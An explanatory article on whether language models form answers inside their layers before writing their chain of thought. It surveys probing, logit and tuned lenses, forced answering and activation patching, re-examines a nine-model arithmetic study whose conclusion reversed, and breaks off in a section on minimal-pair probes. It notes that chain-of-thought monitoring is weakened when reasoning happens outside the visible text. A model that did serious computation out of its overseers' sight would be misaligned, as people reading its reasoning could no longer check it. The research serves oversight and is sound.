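# Whether internal reasoning dynamics in language models generalise across model families and sizes

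## What answer timing means and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues a passage of text one fragment at a time, computing a probability for every possible next fragment before adding one. Many current models write out some working before they answer a question. Researchers call this working the chain of thought (CoT). A reasoning model is one trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought.

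A model's written reasoning shows only part of its computation, because the network also works on the problem inside its layers while it processes the question. A correct answer may therefore have formed before the model wrote anything, on the first line of its reasoning, or on the last. Research on answer timing tries to find out which. This matters partly because people oversee AI systems by reading their chains of thought, and text that a model writes after the answer has formed is weak evidence of where the answer came from.

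As Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, the existing evidence seems to conflict. Several studies have found traces of later reasoning steps, or of the final answer, in a model's internal states before the model writes them. Theorists, however, argue that a transformer needs written steps for tasks that chain many operations together. Both could be right, for different tasks or different models.

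### Layers, tokens and passes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words, parts of longer words, digits or punctuation marks. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. If h(ℓ) stands for the hidden state after layer ℓ, each layer computes

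h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Attention brings in information from other positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so earlier results tend to persist. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this running total as a channel through which the layers exchange information. After the last layer, a matrix W converts the hidden state at the final position into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one new token.

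In a forward pass, each hidden state can draw only on the layer below, at its own position and earlier ones. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that information can therefore travel at most L steps in one pass through L layers. A longer question makes the computation wider but no deeper. The fixed depth is a problem only where one step needs the result of the step before. Adding sixteen numbers takes four rounds if the network adds them in pairs, so a long sum is less of a problem than a long chain of dependent operations.

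A model can get around the limit by writing a token, which enters at the first layer so that the next pass can build on it with all L layers. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, observe that in a standard transformer this is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones. A result that first appears in layer 30 cannot reach layer 2 at any position until the model writes it down. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 16 bits, but later passes can also use what the lower layers stored at earlier positions.

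*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth can, with T written steps, solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. Without written steps, and with numbers of fixed precision, it can solve only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. These theorems concern problems that grow while the model stays the same. They give little information about short problems, which may need no more than a few dozen layers, so for those the timing of the answer has to be measured.

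The prompt "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" needs two additions, and the natural route is to compute B first. At one extreme, the model computes the answer while reading the prompt. It cannot do so at "A = 1 + B", because B has no value yet and hidden states don't depend on later positions. The earliest it can compute 5 is at the token "3". In a higher layer, at the same or a later position, attention can then retrieve the "1" and the network can compute 6. The model might also add 1, 2 and 3 in one step without computing 5. If the model writes "B = 5, so A = 6" after either computation, it had already computed the answer before writing the first word.

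At the other extreme, the hidden states at the end of the prompt hold only the three numbers and the relations between them. The pass that writes "5" does the first addition, the "5" comes back in as input, and a later pass does the second. The model could also compute 5 while reading the prompt and 6 while writing. The visible text can be identical in every case, so researchers have to examine the model's internal states to find when the answer formed, and they have to specify both a token position and a layer.

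### Five instruments

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states. For the running example, they would run the model on several thousand problems of the same form, save the hidden state at one layer and one position (the question mark, say), and label each saved state with its answer. The probe computes

ŷ = softmax(Vh + b)

where h is the hidden state and training adjusts only the matrix V and the offset b. If the probe predicts the answers to unseen problems well above chance, the answer is decodable at that place. Repeating the procedure across layers and positions gives a map of when it becomes so.

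A linear probe can predict the answer accurately even when the model has not computed it. Suppose a hidden state stores 1, 2 and 3 as separate quantities and the network has not added them. A linear probe can still output 6 by giving each candidate answer k the score k·s − k²/2, where s is the sum of the three quantities. That score is linear in the hidden state and highest at k = 6, so the probe has done the addition. A common safeguard, which Barez and colleagues recommend, is a control task, in which researchers train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. This can detect a probe that memorises its labels, but not one that does the addition. Low accuracy is also inconclusive, because the hidden state may contain the answer in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

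The logit lens needs no training. It treats a middle layer's hidden state as if it were the last and applies the model's own output matrix to it:

logits(ℓ) = W · norm(h(ℓ))

where norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output step. If "6" tops the list at layer 20, the state at layer 20 already favours the right answer. This is a stricter test than a probe. According to *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), high accuracy under the lens means that the answer lies along a direction from which the model itself later decodes, which implies that a probe would find it as well. The reverse need not hold.

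The lens relies on middle layers using the same format as the last one, and in some families they do not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the lens failed to give plausible predictions for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. In BLOOM and OPT, its top choice in more than half the layers was often the input token. The lens was also biased. In one GPT-Neo model, its average prediction at most layers differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by 0.0068 bits. Comparing families with the raw lens could therefore make errors in the lens look like differences in timing.

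Their tuned lens removes much of the bias by applying a trained matrix and offset at each layer, fitted so that the result matches the model's final output. Because the target is the final output, the tuned lens can miss intermediate results, such as the 5 in the example. Both lenses also read one token at a time, so an answer that spans several tokens may appear only as an ambiguous first token.

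Forced answering uses only the model's outputs. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a chain of thought after each sentence, had the model answer from the part that remained, and counted how often that answer matched the one it gave after the full text. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) adapts the method to reasoning models. After each reasoning step, it inserts the marker that closes the reasoning, adds a short cue such as the opening of an answer line, and records what the model writes next. This produces a sequence of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer with no reasoning and Aₙ is the answer after all of it.

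The model can still compute after the cut. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) notes that a forced answer draws on all layers' states over the preceding text, and that the model runs a few more passes before the answer appears. If researchers cut the example after "B = 5", the model may well answer 6, because one addition fits easily into a pass. That answer would not show that 6 was represented anywhere in the model before the cut. Forced answering measures what the model can produce from a partial chain, which gives an early bound on when the written steps stop being needed.

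Activation patching changes hidden states and watches the output. Researchers run the model on two prompts, say "B = 2 + 3" (answer 6) and "B = 2 + 4" (answer 7), copy the hidden state at a chosen layer and position from one run into the other, and let the rest of the computation proceed. With M as some score of the output, such as the logit of "6" minus the logit of "7", the effect of a set of states S on prompt x is

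effect(S, x) = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S replaced)

If the score moves towards 7, the replaced states carried information that the model used. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of copying. Copying states from the intact run into the altered one tests whether they are enough to restore the answer, while copying altered states into the intact run tests whether the answer depends on them.

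A patching effect at the token "3" in an early layer may mean only that the patch swapped an input number, before the model had formed any sum. Comparing the original prompt with "A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3" helps separate B from the answer, because the answer is still 6 but B is now 4. Swapping states that hold only B would change the output, while swapping states that hold only the answer would not. A patch with no effect does not prove that the patched state lacks the value, since the network may keep a second copy elsewhere. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of score and the way of altering the prompt can change the conclusion, and that some alterations may push the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text.

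Steering adds a direction to the hidden states. A common recipe takes the average state over prompts of one kind, subtracts the average over prompts of another, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model runs:

v = mean(h | answer 6) − mean(h | answer 7), then h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. If the output moves towards 6, the direction can influence the answer. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction found on one task or model may fail on another, and that a push can succeed through pathways the model does not normally use. Random directions of the same length are a sensible comparison, because any large enough disturbance will change some answers.

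### Decodable, used, settled

Reports of early answers tend to conflate three claims. An answer is decodable at some point if a probe can predict it from the hidden states there. It is used if changing those states changes the model's later output. It is settled if the model's preferred answer no longer changes from that point on.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a toy case that separates the first two claims. A label Z is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the last hidden state holds Z exactly. The output step gives class 0 a score of 0 and class 1 a score of Z − 2, which is either −2 or −1, so the model always outputs class 0. A probe on the hidden state would be right every time, while the model would be right half the time. Real networks can likewise carry information from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

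One way to test for use is to erase what the probe found. Barez and colleagues describe a procedure that removes from h its component along the probe's direction w:

h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

If the model then performs worse, that is evidence that it relied on the information. If its performance doesn't change, the information may still matter, because the network can hold it in more than one place.

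Whether an answer has settled is a question about time, and it needs a definition of its own. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, supply one for yes/no questions. At each token t they use the model's own probabilities to score the permitted wordings of each answer, and take the difference

δ(t) = S(yes) − S(no)

where S is the logarithm of the total probability of an answer's wordings. The commitment time is the first token, before the text gives the answer away, at which three conditions hold: the favoured answer is the one the model eventually gives, |δ| is at least 2 (a preference of about 88 per cent), and the favourite never flips afterwards. The lead is the number of tokens from there to the point where the text reveals the answer. No probe enters into this definition.

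A researcher can identify the moment of commitment only after the model has finished writing, because the answer must never flip afterwards. The model can commit to a wrong answer. The score also depends on which wordings the researcher permits. Letting the model finish its text again from some midpoint and checking that the answer stays the same is uninformative when the model always picks its most probable token, because it will reproduce the same text and answer.

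An answer can have some of the three properties without the others. An early guess may be decodable and in use, yet later reasoning may still overturn it. A forced answer may be the same after every step, and so count as settled, even though the model's hidden states at the end of the prompt contain no answer. This can happen when the model repeats a short calculation each time it is forced to answer. Researchers also have to specify whether they mean the correct answer or the one the model eventually gives, since a probe trained on the correct answer may do badly on the questions the model gets wrong.

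### What it means for a finding to generalise

In the loosest sense, a pattern generalises if it appears in the same qualitative form in other models. If 5 becomes decodable before 6 in a dozen networks, the order generalises, even if it happens at layer 10 in one and layer 25 in another.

In a stricter sense, generalising means that different models give the same numbers, which requires a common scale. Xu and colleagues concentrate on layer 21 of a 28-layer model and layer 48 of a 64-layer model, both three quarters of the way up. Positions in the text need similar care, because "halfway through the chain" is 500 characters into one model's reasoning and 5,000 into another's. Accuracies are comparable only when the chance level is the same, and it is 25 per cent for four options and 10 per cent for a single digit.

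In the strictest sense, generalisation means that the same instrument or internal direction works in another model without retraining. This is impossible when the two models' hidden states have different lengths, because a probe built for one does not fit the other without a fitted translation between them. It can be tested within a lineage. Belrose and colleagues applied a tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by training LLaMA further, and found that it worked nearly as well as a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

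Barez and colleagues make a related distinction between weak universality, where models converge on the same algorithm, and strong universality, where their internal representations also converge. They consider the strong version less well supported. Zhang and colleagues use a test that helps distinguish the two within one model. They train one readout on several kinds of prompt together and a second on all but one kind, then test the second on the kind left out. If the first succeeds and the second fails, the information is present for every kind of prompt but lies along different directions. The same logic applies to comparisons between models whose hidden states have equal length.

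No accepted theory predicts which findings will transfer. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field lacks one. Several differences between models could plausibly matter, though, and size is the obvious one. More parameters usually bring more layers and longer hidden states, and the layers are what extend the chain of dependent steps. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate the longest such chain in one pass of a standard transformer as

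depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with L layers, hidden states of length d, a text of S tokens, and each logarithm rounded up. For d = 4,096 and S = 8,192 the bracket comes to 78. Doubling the layers doubles the depth, while doubling the text adds only 1 to the bracket.

Parameter count is a poor stand-in for depth when architectures differ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran an automatic depth calculator on Google's Gemma 3 12B and on a 28-layer mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. The two use about the same number of parameters per token (11 billion for the second), but the calculator gave an upper bound on depth of 11,268 for Gemma and 4,096 for the mixture-of-experts design. Other designs differ more drastically. A looped model runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, and a model with latent reasoning feeds its hidden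 states back in place of tokens, so both can do long serial work that does not appear in the text.

The effects of model family and training are hard to separate because developers change the data, architecture and training recipe together. Two models of equal depth may differ in how much reinforcement learning they have had, and therefore in how long they reason and how often they restate or recheck a result. Xu and colleagues tried to reduce this confounding by taking a model with no built-in thinking mode, training it on the tasks they studied, and comparing it with a ready-made reasoning model.

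Tokeniser differences are easy to overlook, but they affect measurements of answer timing. Vocabularies range from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to more than 250,000 in BLOOM. If one model reads "15" as a single token and another reads it as "1" followed by "5", a probe at the last digit is applied to the token for the whole number in the first model but to the token for only the final digit in the second. A logit lens that shows "1" in the second model also doesn't distinguish 15 from 12.

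## Two-step arithmetic in nine models

The problem "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" comes from *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, a paper whose conclusion reversed between versions. The early versions (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) reported that language models solve a simple sub-problem such as B = 2 + 3 while they read the prompt. The version published in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), reported that the models solve it while they write the chain of thought. Both conclusions were based on the same nine models, and each was reported to hold for all nine.

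### The task and the probes

The problems are short strings of linked equations in five levels.

| Level | Example | Calculations needed | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 1 + B, B = 2; A = ? | 1 | The prompt states B outright |
| 2 | A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A; B = ? | 2 | A reader can solve the equations in order |
| 3 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ? | 2 | The first equation depends on the second |
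| 4 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ? | 2 | C is irrelevant to the answer |
| 5 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ? | 3 | Two variables have to wait for a later one |

The real problems use random letters and digits, with either addition or subtraction, and every value is a single digit. Three solved examples come before each question, so the model copies their format. At level 3 it copies both equations, writes "B = 5", repeats the first equation, substitutes the value to get "A = 1 + 5", and ends with "A = 6". This fixed format puts the same kind of token at the same position in every problem of a level, so the researchers can train a separate probe for each position.

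They did this for every position, every layer and every variable. For Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, that makes close to three thousand probes for level 3 alone. Each is a linear classifier with ten outputs, one per digit, trained on the hidden states from 10,000 problems and tested on 2,000 others. To turn all these accuracies into a single time for each variable v, the researchers define

t*(v) = min { t : max over ℓ of acc(t, ℓ, v) > 0.9 }

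where acc(t, ℓ, v) is the test accuracy of the probe for v at position t and layer ℓ. In words, t* is the first position at which a probe at some layer is right more than 90 per cent of the time. Position 0 is the start of the chain, so a negative t* means that the value was readable while the model was still reading the prompt. They also report the best accuracy that any probe reached before the chain began, which shows how close a variable came to the threshold.

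t* measures when a value becomes decodable, and it does not distinguish 89 per cent from 20 per cent.

### The early result

In the April 2025 version, the best probe for B before the chain was right on 86.5 to 100 per cent of level-3 problems in all nine models. These were Qwen2.5 at 7B, 14B and 32B, Qwen2.5-Math 7B (further trained on mathematics), Yi1.5 at 9B and 34B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral-Nemo 12B. The final answer A, which takes two calculations, became readable only during the chain. Kudo and colleagues concluded that models solve one-step sub-problems before they start writing and do longer calculations during the chain.

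This finding seemed to generalise. It held for four model families and for sizes from 3B to 34B. It also held when 50 random examples replaced the three matching ones in the prompt. On level 4, probes for Qwen2.5 7B read B before the chain with 99.2 per cent accuracy when the prompt used matching examples and 99.9 per cent when it used random ones.

The irrelevant variable C was also readable, at 99.1 per cent. Kudo and colleagues took this as a sign that the models calculated C unnecessarily, since the examples in the prompt showed that nobody would ask for it.

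They also checked whether their probes could tell different models apart by training two small eight-layer transformers from scratch. The "expert" was trained only on level-4 problems and could learn to skip the third equation, while the "general" model was trained on random mixtures of equations. The probe for C peaked at 21.5 per cent in the expert and 98.2 per cent in the general model, so the method gave a low score when a model could learn to ignore a variable.

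A probe can read C = 9 from a single hidden state only if that state contains information about both the 4 and the 5. A model that ignores the equation may never bring the two digits into one state, in which case the probe fails. But a model that brings them together without adding them would still pass this check if the probe could do the addition itself.

### The published result

The EACL version repeats the measurement with the same nine models and gets very different numbers. The table shows the results for level 3. For April 2025, it lists the lowest accuracy among the models.

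| Model | B before the chain, April 2025 | B before the chain, 2026 | A before the chain, 2026 | t* for B, 2026 | t* for A, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | at least 86.5% | 50.5% | 17.9% | 16 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | at least 86.5% | 50.5% | 17.8% | 16 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | at least 86.5% | 67.4% | 17.8% | 15 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | at least 86.5% | 56.1% | 18.6% | 15 | 35 |
| Yi1.5 9B | at least 86.5% | 36.9% | 17.8% | 18 | 41 |
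| Yi1.5 34B | at least 86.5% | 37.4% | 22.4% | 18 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | at least 86.5% | 29.6% | 26.0% | 16 | 35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | at least 86.5% | 33.2% | 17.8% | 17 | 36 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | at least 86.5% | 28.9% | 17.8% | 16 | 36 |

Probe accuracy for B fell by at least 19 points in every model, and by more than 57 in Mistral-Nemo. No probe for B now passes 90 per cent before the chain of thought. In all nine models, t* falls inside the written equation "B = 5" for B and "A = 6" for A. In Qwen2.5 7B, B becomes readable at position 16, one position before the model writes the digit 5. Kudo and colleagues therefore conclude that models compute sub-answers as they write, and that in this setting the chain of thought faithfully records the computation.

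Five of the nine models have exactly the same accuracy for A before the chain, 17.8 per cent. Different networks are unlikely to match by chance, so the probes probably found no information about A and always guessed the most common digit in the test set. That would make 17.8 per cent the baseline for this measurement. Accuracy for B is above it, so the prompt states do contain some information about B, but far less than the April figures implied.

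For level 4 the earlier and later figures for Qwen2.5 7B can stand side by side, variable by variable.

| Variable (level 4, Qwen2.5 7B) | Best accuracy before the chain, early version | Best accuracy before the chain, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A (two calculations) | 46.0% | 17.2% |
| B (one calculation) | 99.2% | 47.7% |
| C (one calculation, irrelevant) | 99.1% | 43.7% |

The interpretation of C reversed along with its accuracy. C had earlier served as evidence of redundant computation in the same model, but in 2026 the researchers suggested that models may have an efficient mechanism that skips variables they don't need.

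### How a probe can learn the sums itself

In the published version, one visible change in the design is that no arithmetic expression appears in both the training and the test set. If 1 + 2 occurs in a training problem, it occurs in no test problem. Kudo and colleagues say that this is to stop the probe from simply memorising answers. They don't discuss the earlier figures or explain the drop, so the new split is an inferred cause. The inference is strong, because the settings for training the probes (the number of problems, the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data) are identical in the two versions.

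B's equation has few enough possible forms for a model to memorise. There are only 110, made up of 55 additions of two digits with a single-digit sum and 55 subtractions with a non-negative result. If 10,000 training problems use these forms about equally, each appears around 90 times. With a random split into training and test problems, practically every test problem would contain an expression that also appears in training. Removing duplicate problems wouldn't help, because a problem with new variable names counts as new even if the arithmetic is the same.

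Now suppose that the hidden state at the last digit of "B = 2 + 3" records the digits 2 and 3 and the plus sign, but that the network has not added them. The states from thousands of problems then fall into 110 clusters, one for each expression. Because the hidden state has thousands of dimensions, a linear classifier can usually learn any assignment of labels to these clusters. It can learn that the cluster for 2 + 3 goes with 5 and the cluster for 7 − 1 with 6, but it could equally well have learned that 2 + 3 goes with 8 if the researchers had labelled the training data that way. When 2 + 3 appears at test time under new variable names, the classifier outputs 5. Its accuracy is close to 100 per cent even though the network has not done the addition, because the training labels supplied the sums.

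Withholding expressions from the probe's training data prevents this. If 2 + 3 is withheld, the probe has not learned a label for its cluster, so it can succeed only if the state for 2 + 3 shares something with the states for 1 + 4 and 6 − 1, which it has learned to label 5. A model that has computed the sum would plausibly have such a shared feature. The control task that Barez and colleagues recommend could also have exposed the problem if each expression had received one random digit as its label.

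The same reasoning also applies, though less strongly, to the final answer. A two-equation problem at level 3 has only 1,210 possible combinations of digits and signs, so a training set of 10,000 would contain each about eight times. This may be why accuracy for A on level 4 also dropped, from 46.0 to 17.2 per cent.

Under the strict new split, a probe can miss a sum that the state contains. It can fit its training data by recognising expressions, and it will then do badly on new ones. So an accuracy of 30 or 50 per cent doesn't prove that the model had no answer. The split may also be too lenient in one respect. As stated, the rule covers only identical expressions, so it would still allow 3 + 2 in training and 2 + 3 in testing. If the model represents the two similarly, some of the remaining accuracy for B could come from that similarity.

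Level 1 gives some reassurance that the later probes work. The prompt there states "B = 2", so B needs no calculation, and the probes read it before the chain with 100 per cent accuracy in all nine models. Accuracy for A, the one-step answer on the same level, is only 18.0 to 41.8 per cent. The probes can therefore read a value that the prompt states, but they fail to find the result of a calculation.

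### Why nine agreeing models were weak evidence

Testing nine models guards against mistaking a peculiarity of one network for a general result, but not against an error in the measurement, because every model goes through the same one. All nine networks receive the digits and the sign as input and probably keep them in their hidden states, since they need them to write the chain. A probe that can look up sums will succeed on any network of this kind. The models' results did agree, but they agreed because all nine models had retained the question.

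The other robustness checks had the same weakness, because they did not vary the overlap between training and test problems. Changing the examples in the prompt barely changed the result in either the early version (99.2 against 99.9 per cent for B) or the published one (47.7 against 49.4 per cent), even though the two versions' results contradict each other. Support for a claim that a pattern holds across model families therefore depends less on the number of models than on whether any of the tests could have come out differently if the interpretation of the probe were wrong.

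The published result also comes from applying a single method to all nine models. It holds on the other levels, and at thresholds of 85 and 95 per cent as well as 90, with t* typically moving by no more than a token. These checks guard against an unlucky choice of threshold, but they don't address the possibility that the new split makes probes fail on values that the model has computed. A later team re-tested the result with similar questions in mind.

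### Size and family in the published numbers

The April version hinted that larger models answer sooner, mainly because Yi 34B seemed to reach the answer before Yi 9B. That hint disappeared along with the main result. At level 3 the two Yi models now have the same t* for B (18) and for A (41), and their accuracies for B before the chain are 36.9 and 37.4 per cent. At levels 2 and 4 the smaller model is slightly more accurate on its first sub-answer.

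Something like a size effect remains in Qwen2.5, but only in the partial accuracies. The 32B model scores 67.4 per cent on B at level 3, against 50.5 for both smaller models, and it also leads them by more than 11 points on the easiest sub-answer at levels 2, 4 and 5. The 14B model never beats the 7B model on these measures, so accuracy doesn't rise steadily with size. The 32B model doesn't cross the threshold meaningfully earlier either, because its t* for B is 15, which falls within the same written equation as the other models' t*.

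Family makes a more consistent difference. At every level from 2 to 5, each of the four Qwen models is more accurate on the first sub-answer before the chain than any model from another family. Depth doesn't explain this, since Qwen2.5 14B and Yi1.5 9B both have 48 layers but score 50.5 and 36.9 per cent on B at level 3. The cause could be the training data or how the tokeniser splits the equations, but the experiment wasn't designed to separate them.

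The tokeniser probably explains another difference. B becomes readable at position 18 in the Yi models and at 15 to 17 in the rest, and A becomes readable at 41 in Yi and at 35 or 36 in the rest. Measured in equations, though, the times are identical. Yi most likely splits the same text into more tokens, so token counts alone are a poor basis for saying that one family answers later than another.

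The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, does not fit the pattern, seemingly because it makes mistakes. It gets only 38 per cent of level-5 problems right, and none of the probes for that level's variables reaches 90 per cent at any point before or during the chain. The probes learn to predict the correct values, so they can't do well where the model writes wrong ones. In some level-3 problems that the model got wrong, the probe for B predicted the correct digit at an earlier step and a wrong one just before the model wrote it. Kudo and colleagues leave the cause open.

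### What patching showed in each version

Both versions also used activation patching. In the early version, the researchers ran Qwen2.5 7B on level 3 and replaced its states in layers 12 and above with states from another problem. They did this at two positions where the probe decoded B well, apparently at the end of B's equation in the prompt. When the model then wrote its own chain, its final answer always switched to the other problem's answer. The answer never switched when they patched positions where the probe decoded B poorly. It also never changed when they patched the first two positions but made the model follow the original chain.

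The switch in every case would be expected whether or not the model had computed B before writing the chain. The patched states would also have carried the digits of the expression. A model that later copies "2 + 3" into its chain has to look back at the prompt, and after the patch it may read "2 + 4" there and compute the sum from that.

In the published version, Kudo and colleagues patch much more systematically. They divide the states into blocks, each covering one equation and four layers, and replace one block at a time over 2,000 test problems. In one example, the model is solving "A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3", where the answer is 6, and receives states from a donor problem, "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4", where the answer is 7. The success rate is the share of cases where the output changes to the donor's answer. The text of the chain stays fixed, and the model generates only the token under study.

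Patching blocks in the chain strongly affects the final answer, while patching blocks in the prompt has little effect. Patching the chain's own "B = 2 + 3" changes the 5 in "B = 5", but patching the same equation in the prompt does almost nothing. The 5 in "A = 1 + 5" depends on the earlier statement "B = 5", and patching the calculation behind that statement has no strong effect. Kudo and colleagues infer that the model looks up the written result instead of repeating the sum. They describe the pattern as a recency bias, in which each step depends on the latest place where the text gives what it needs.

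These findings are consistent with the early ones. In both the published experiment and the last of the three early tests, the chain is fixed, and prompt states have little influence once it is written. Kudo and colleagues explicitly set aside whether prompt states shape the chain when a model writes it freely. The reversal between versions therefore concerns the probes, and the patching evidence was always compatible with the later conclusion.

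The patching results hold broadly across the nine models. The prompt's lack of influence on "B = 5" is clearest in the Qwen models, apart from Qwen2.5-Math, while the other families show a weak influence. Yet probes read B best from the prompt states of the Qwen models. Here the families with more decodable information seem to use it less, at least when the chain repeats the same expression.

### The chain's format matters

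That fresh copy comes from the examples in the prompt, which teach the model to write out "B = 2 + 3" again before it gives the value, so it has little need to calculate B earlier. In an appendix, Kudo and colleagues test Qwen2.5 7B with two shorter formats, one in which the model writes only the results, "B = 5, A = 6", and one in which it writes only "A = 6".

| Format | Model's accuracy | B before the output | A before the output |
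|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 100% | 50.5% | 17.9% |
| Results only | 99.5% | 69.7% | 34.8% |
| Final answer only | 77.8% | 69.1% | 40.8% |

Both sub-answers are more readable in the prompt when the model has less space to work in, though neither passes the threshold. The researchers stress that the conclusion survives, because with results only, B and A still cross 90 per cent in the output. The rise still matters for comparisons between models, because a model's tendency to calculate early depends partly on the format it has learned from its examples or training. Two families that write in different styles could therefore differ on this measure even if their abilities were the same.

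The bottom row also shows that a model can do the arithmetic even when probe accuracy on the prompt is low. Qwen2.5 7B answers more than three quarters of the problems correctly without written steps, so it can do both calculations internally. Yet the best probe for A in the prompt is right only 40.8 per cent of the time. Once the output begins, the best accuracy rises to 80.7 per cent, close to the model's own. Most likely, the model does much of the calculation in the passes that produce the answer, once the question has specified which variable to find. But the prompt states could also have contained the answer in a form that a linear probe, tested on unfamiliar sums, doesn't detect.

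## Two tests of what an answer probe reads

Kudo and colleagues first took a probe's success on the prompt as a sign that the model had already computed B, and later took a probe's failure there as a sign that it had not. Two papers from November 2026 test such inferences. Merin's *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) examines hidden states at the end of a prompt and then returns to the arithmetic problems. Han, Kim and Jeon's *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines states inside the chain of thought, where a probe for the final answer may pick up whatever the model is about to write.

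### A digit that an ordinary probe misses

The simplest value a hidden state could hold is a digit copied from the question. Merin took school-level maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset and tested whether the last digit of one number is still present at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. For each question, Merin made ten copies that differ only in that digit, such as one where a character owns 30 stickers and another where the character owns 31. Prompts that differ in a single token are called minimal pairs, and any difference between their hidden states at a later position must come from that token.

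The state for question q with digit d is roughly

h(q, d) = c(q) + v(d) + e(q, d)

where c(q) is what the ten copies share, v(d) is a code for the digit and e is a remainder. Subtracting the average over the ten copies removes c(q). Merin trained a linear probe on the differences and tested it on kinds of question it had not seen. An ordinary probe receives h(q, d) itself and has to find v(d) underneath c(q).

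| Copied digit at the last prompt token (chance 0.10) | Ouro-1.4B | Ouro-2.6B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal-pair probe, 77 questions | 0.92–0.97 | 0.79 on average | 0.88 on average | 0.85 on average |
| Ordinary probe, 77 questions | at most 0.23 | at most 0.17 | at most 0.14 | at most 0.27 |
| Best ordinary probe, 5,249 training questions | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
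| Best ordinary probe, 45,249 training questions | not run | 0.31 | not run | 0.52 |
| Minimal-pair probe on the same test questions | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The two Ouro models are looped. The digit is present in all four models, but an ordinary probe trained on a few dozen questions barely detects it in any of them. More training data improves the probe slowly. The 0.52 comes from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and the probe never exceeded 0.29 at the other layers.

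The reason seems to be that changing the digit moves the state only a little, along directions in which different questions already vary a lot. In Ouro-1.4B the spread among ten copies of a question is 5 to 7 per cent of the spread between questions. When Merin replaced the digit in Qwen2.5-1.5B with random words, the state moved further, along directions in which questions vary just as much, and the ordinary probe then read the word with an accuracy of 0.24 to 0.74.

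The two tests can rank models differently. With 5,249 training questions, the ordinary probe scores 0.43 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.19 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which suggests that the larger model carries the digit to the end of the prompt much better. Minimal pairs on the same test questions put the smaller model slightly ahead (0.91 against 0.86). The ordinary probe's ranking reflects how easily a probe can separate the digit from everything else in the state, which differs between models for reasons that may have little to do with what they compute.

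The minimal-pair probe needs the other copies of a question, so it can show that a digit is present but cannot read one from a new prompt. The gap between it and an ordinary probe is largest when the wording varies. On bare additions, where prompts differ only in their numbers, an ordinary probe reads both operands at 0.96 to 1.00. The problems in the nine-model arithmetic study are closer to this case, since they share a fixed format. Even on those problems, Merin found that an ordinary probe reads the first digit of B's equation at only 0.59 at the last prompt token, where minimal pairs read it at 1.00. With the ordinary probe, a 90 per cent threshold would have counted that digit as absent, although the question states it.

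Successful probes are ambiguous too. Merin added an irrelevant sentence to the problem about the number of benches in a nearby park, and varied either the number or a colour word in that sentence. In Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe read the number at 0.96 to 1.00 and the colour at 0.99 to 1.00, though changing the number altered the first token of the answer in at most 2.6 per cent of the question sets. Every input token that Merin varied left a trace where researchers usually look for computed values. A probe that appears to find the sum 5 may instead be detecting traces of the 2 and the 3.

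### From a trace to a computed value

Merin's protocol tries to rule out such explanations one at a time. It begins with a copy ceiling, the highest accuracy a linear probe could reach if the state held only separate copies of two digits, a and b. To measure it, Merin writes each digit as a one-hot code, a list with a 1 in the digit's place and 0 elsewhere, and trains a linear probe on the codes to predict the candidate value. A probe on the real hidden state has to exceed this ceiling.

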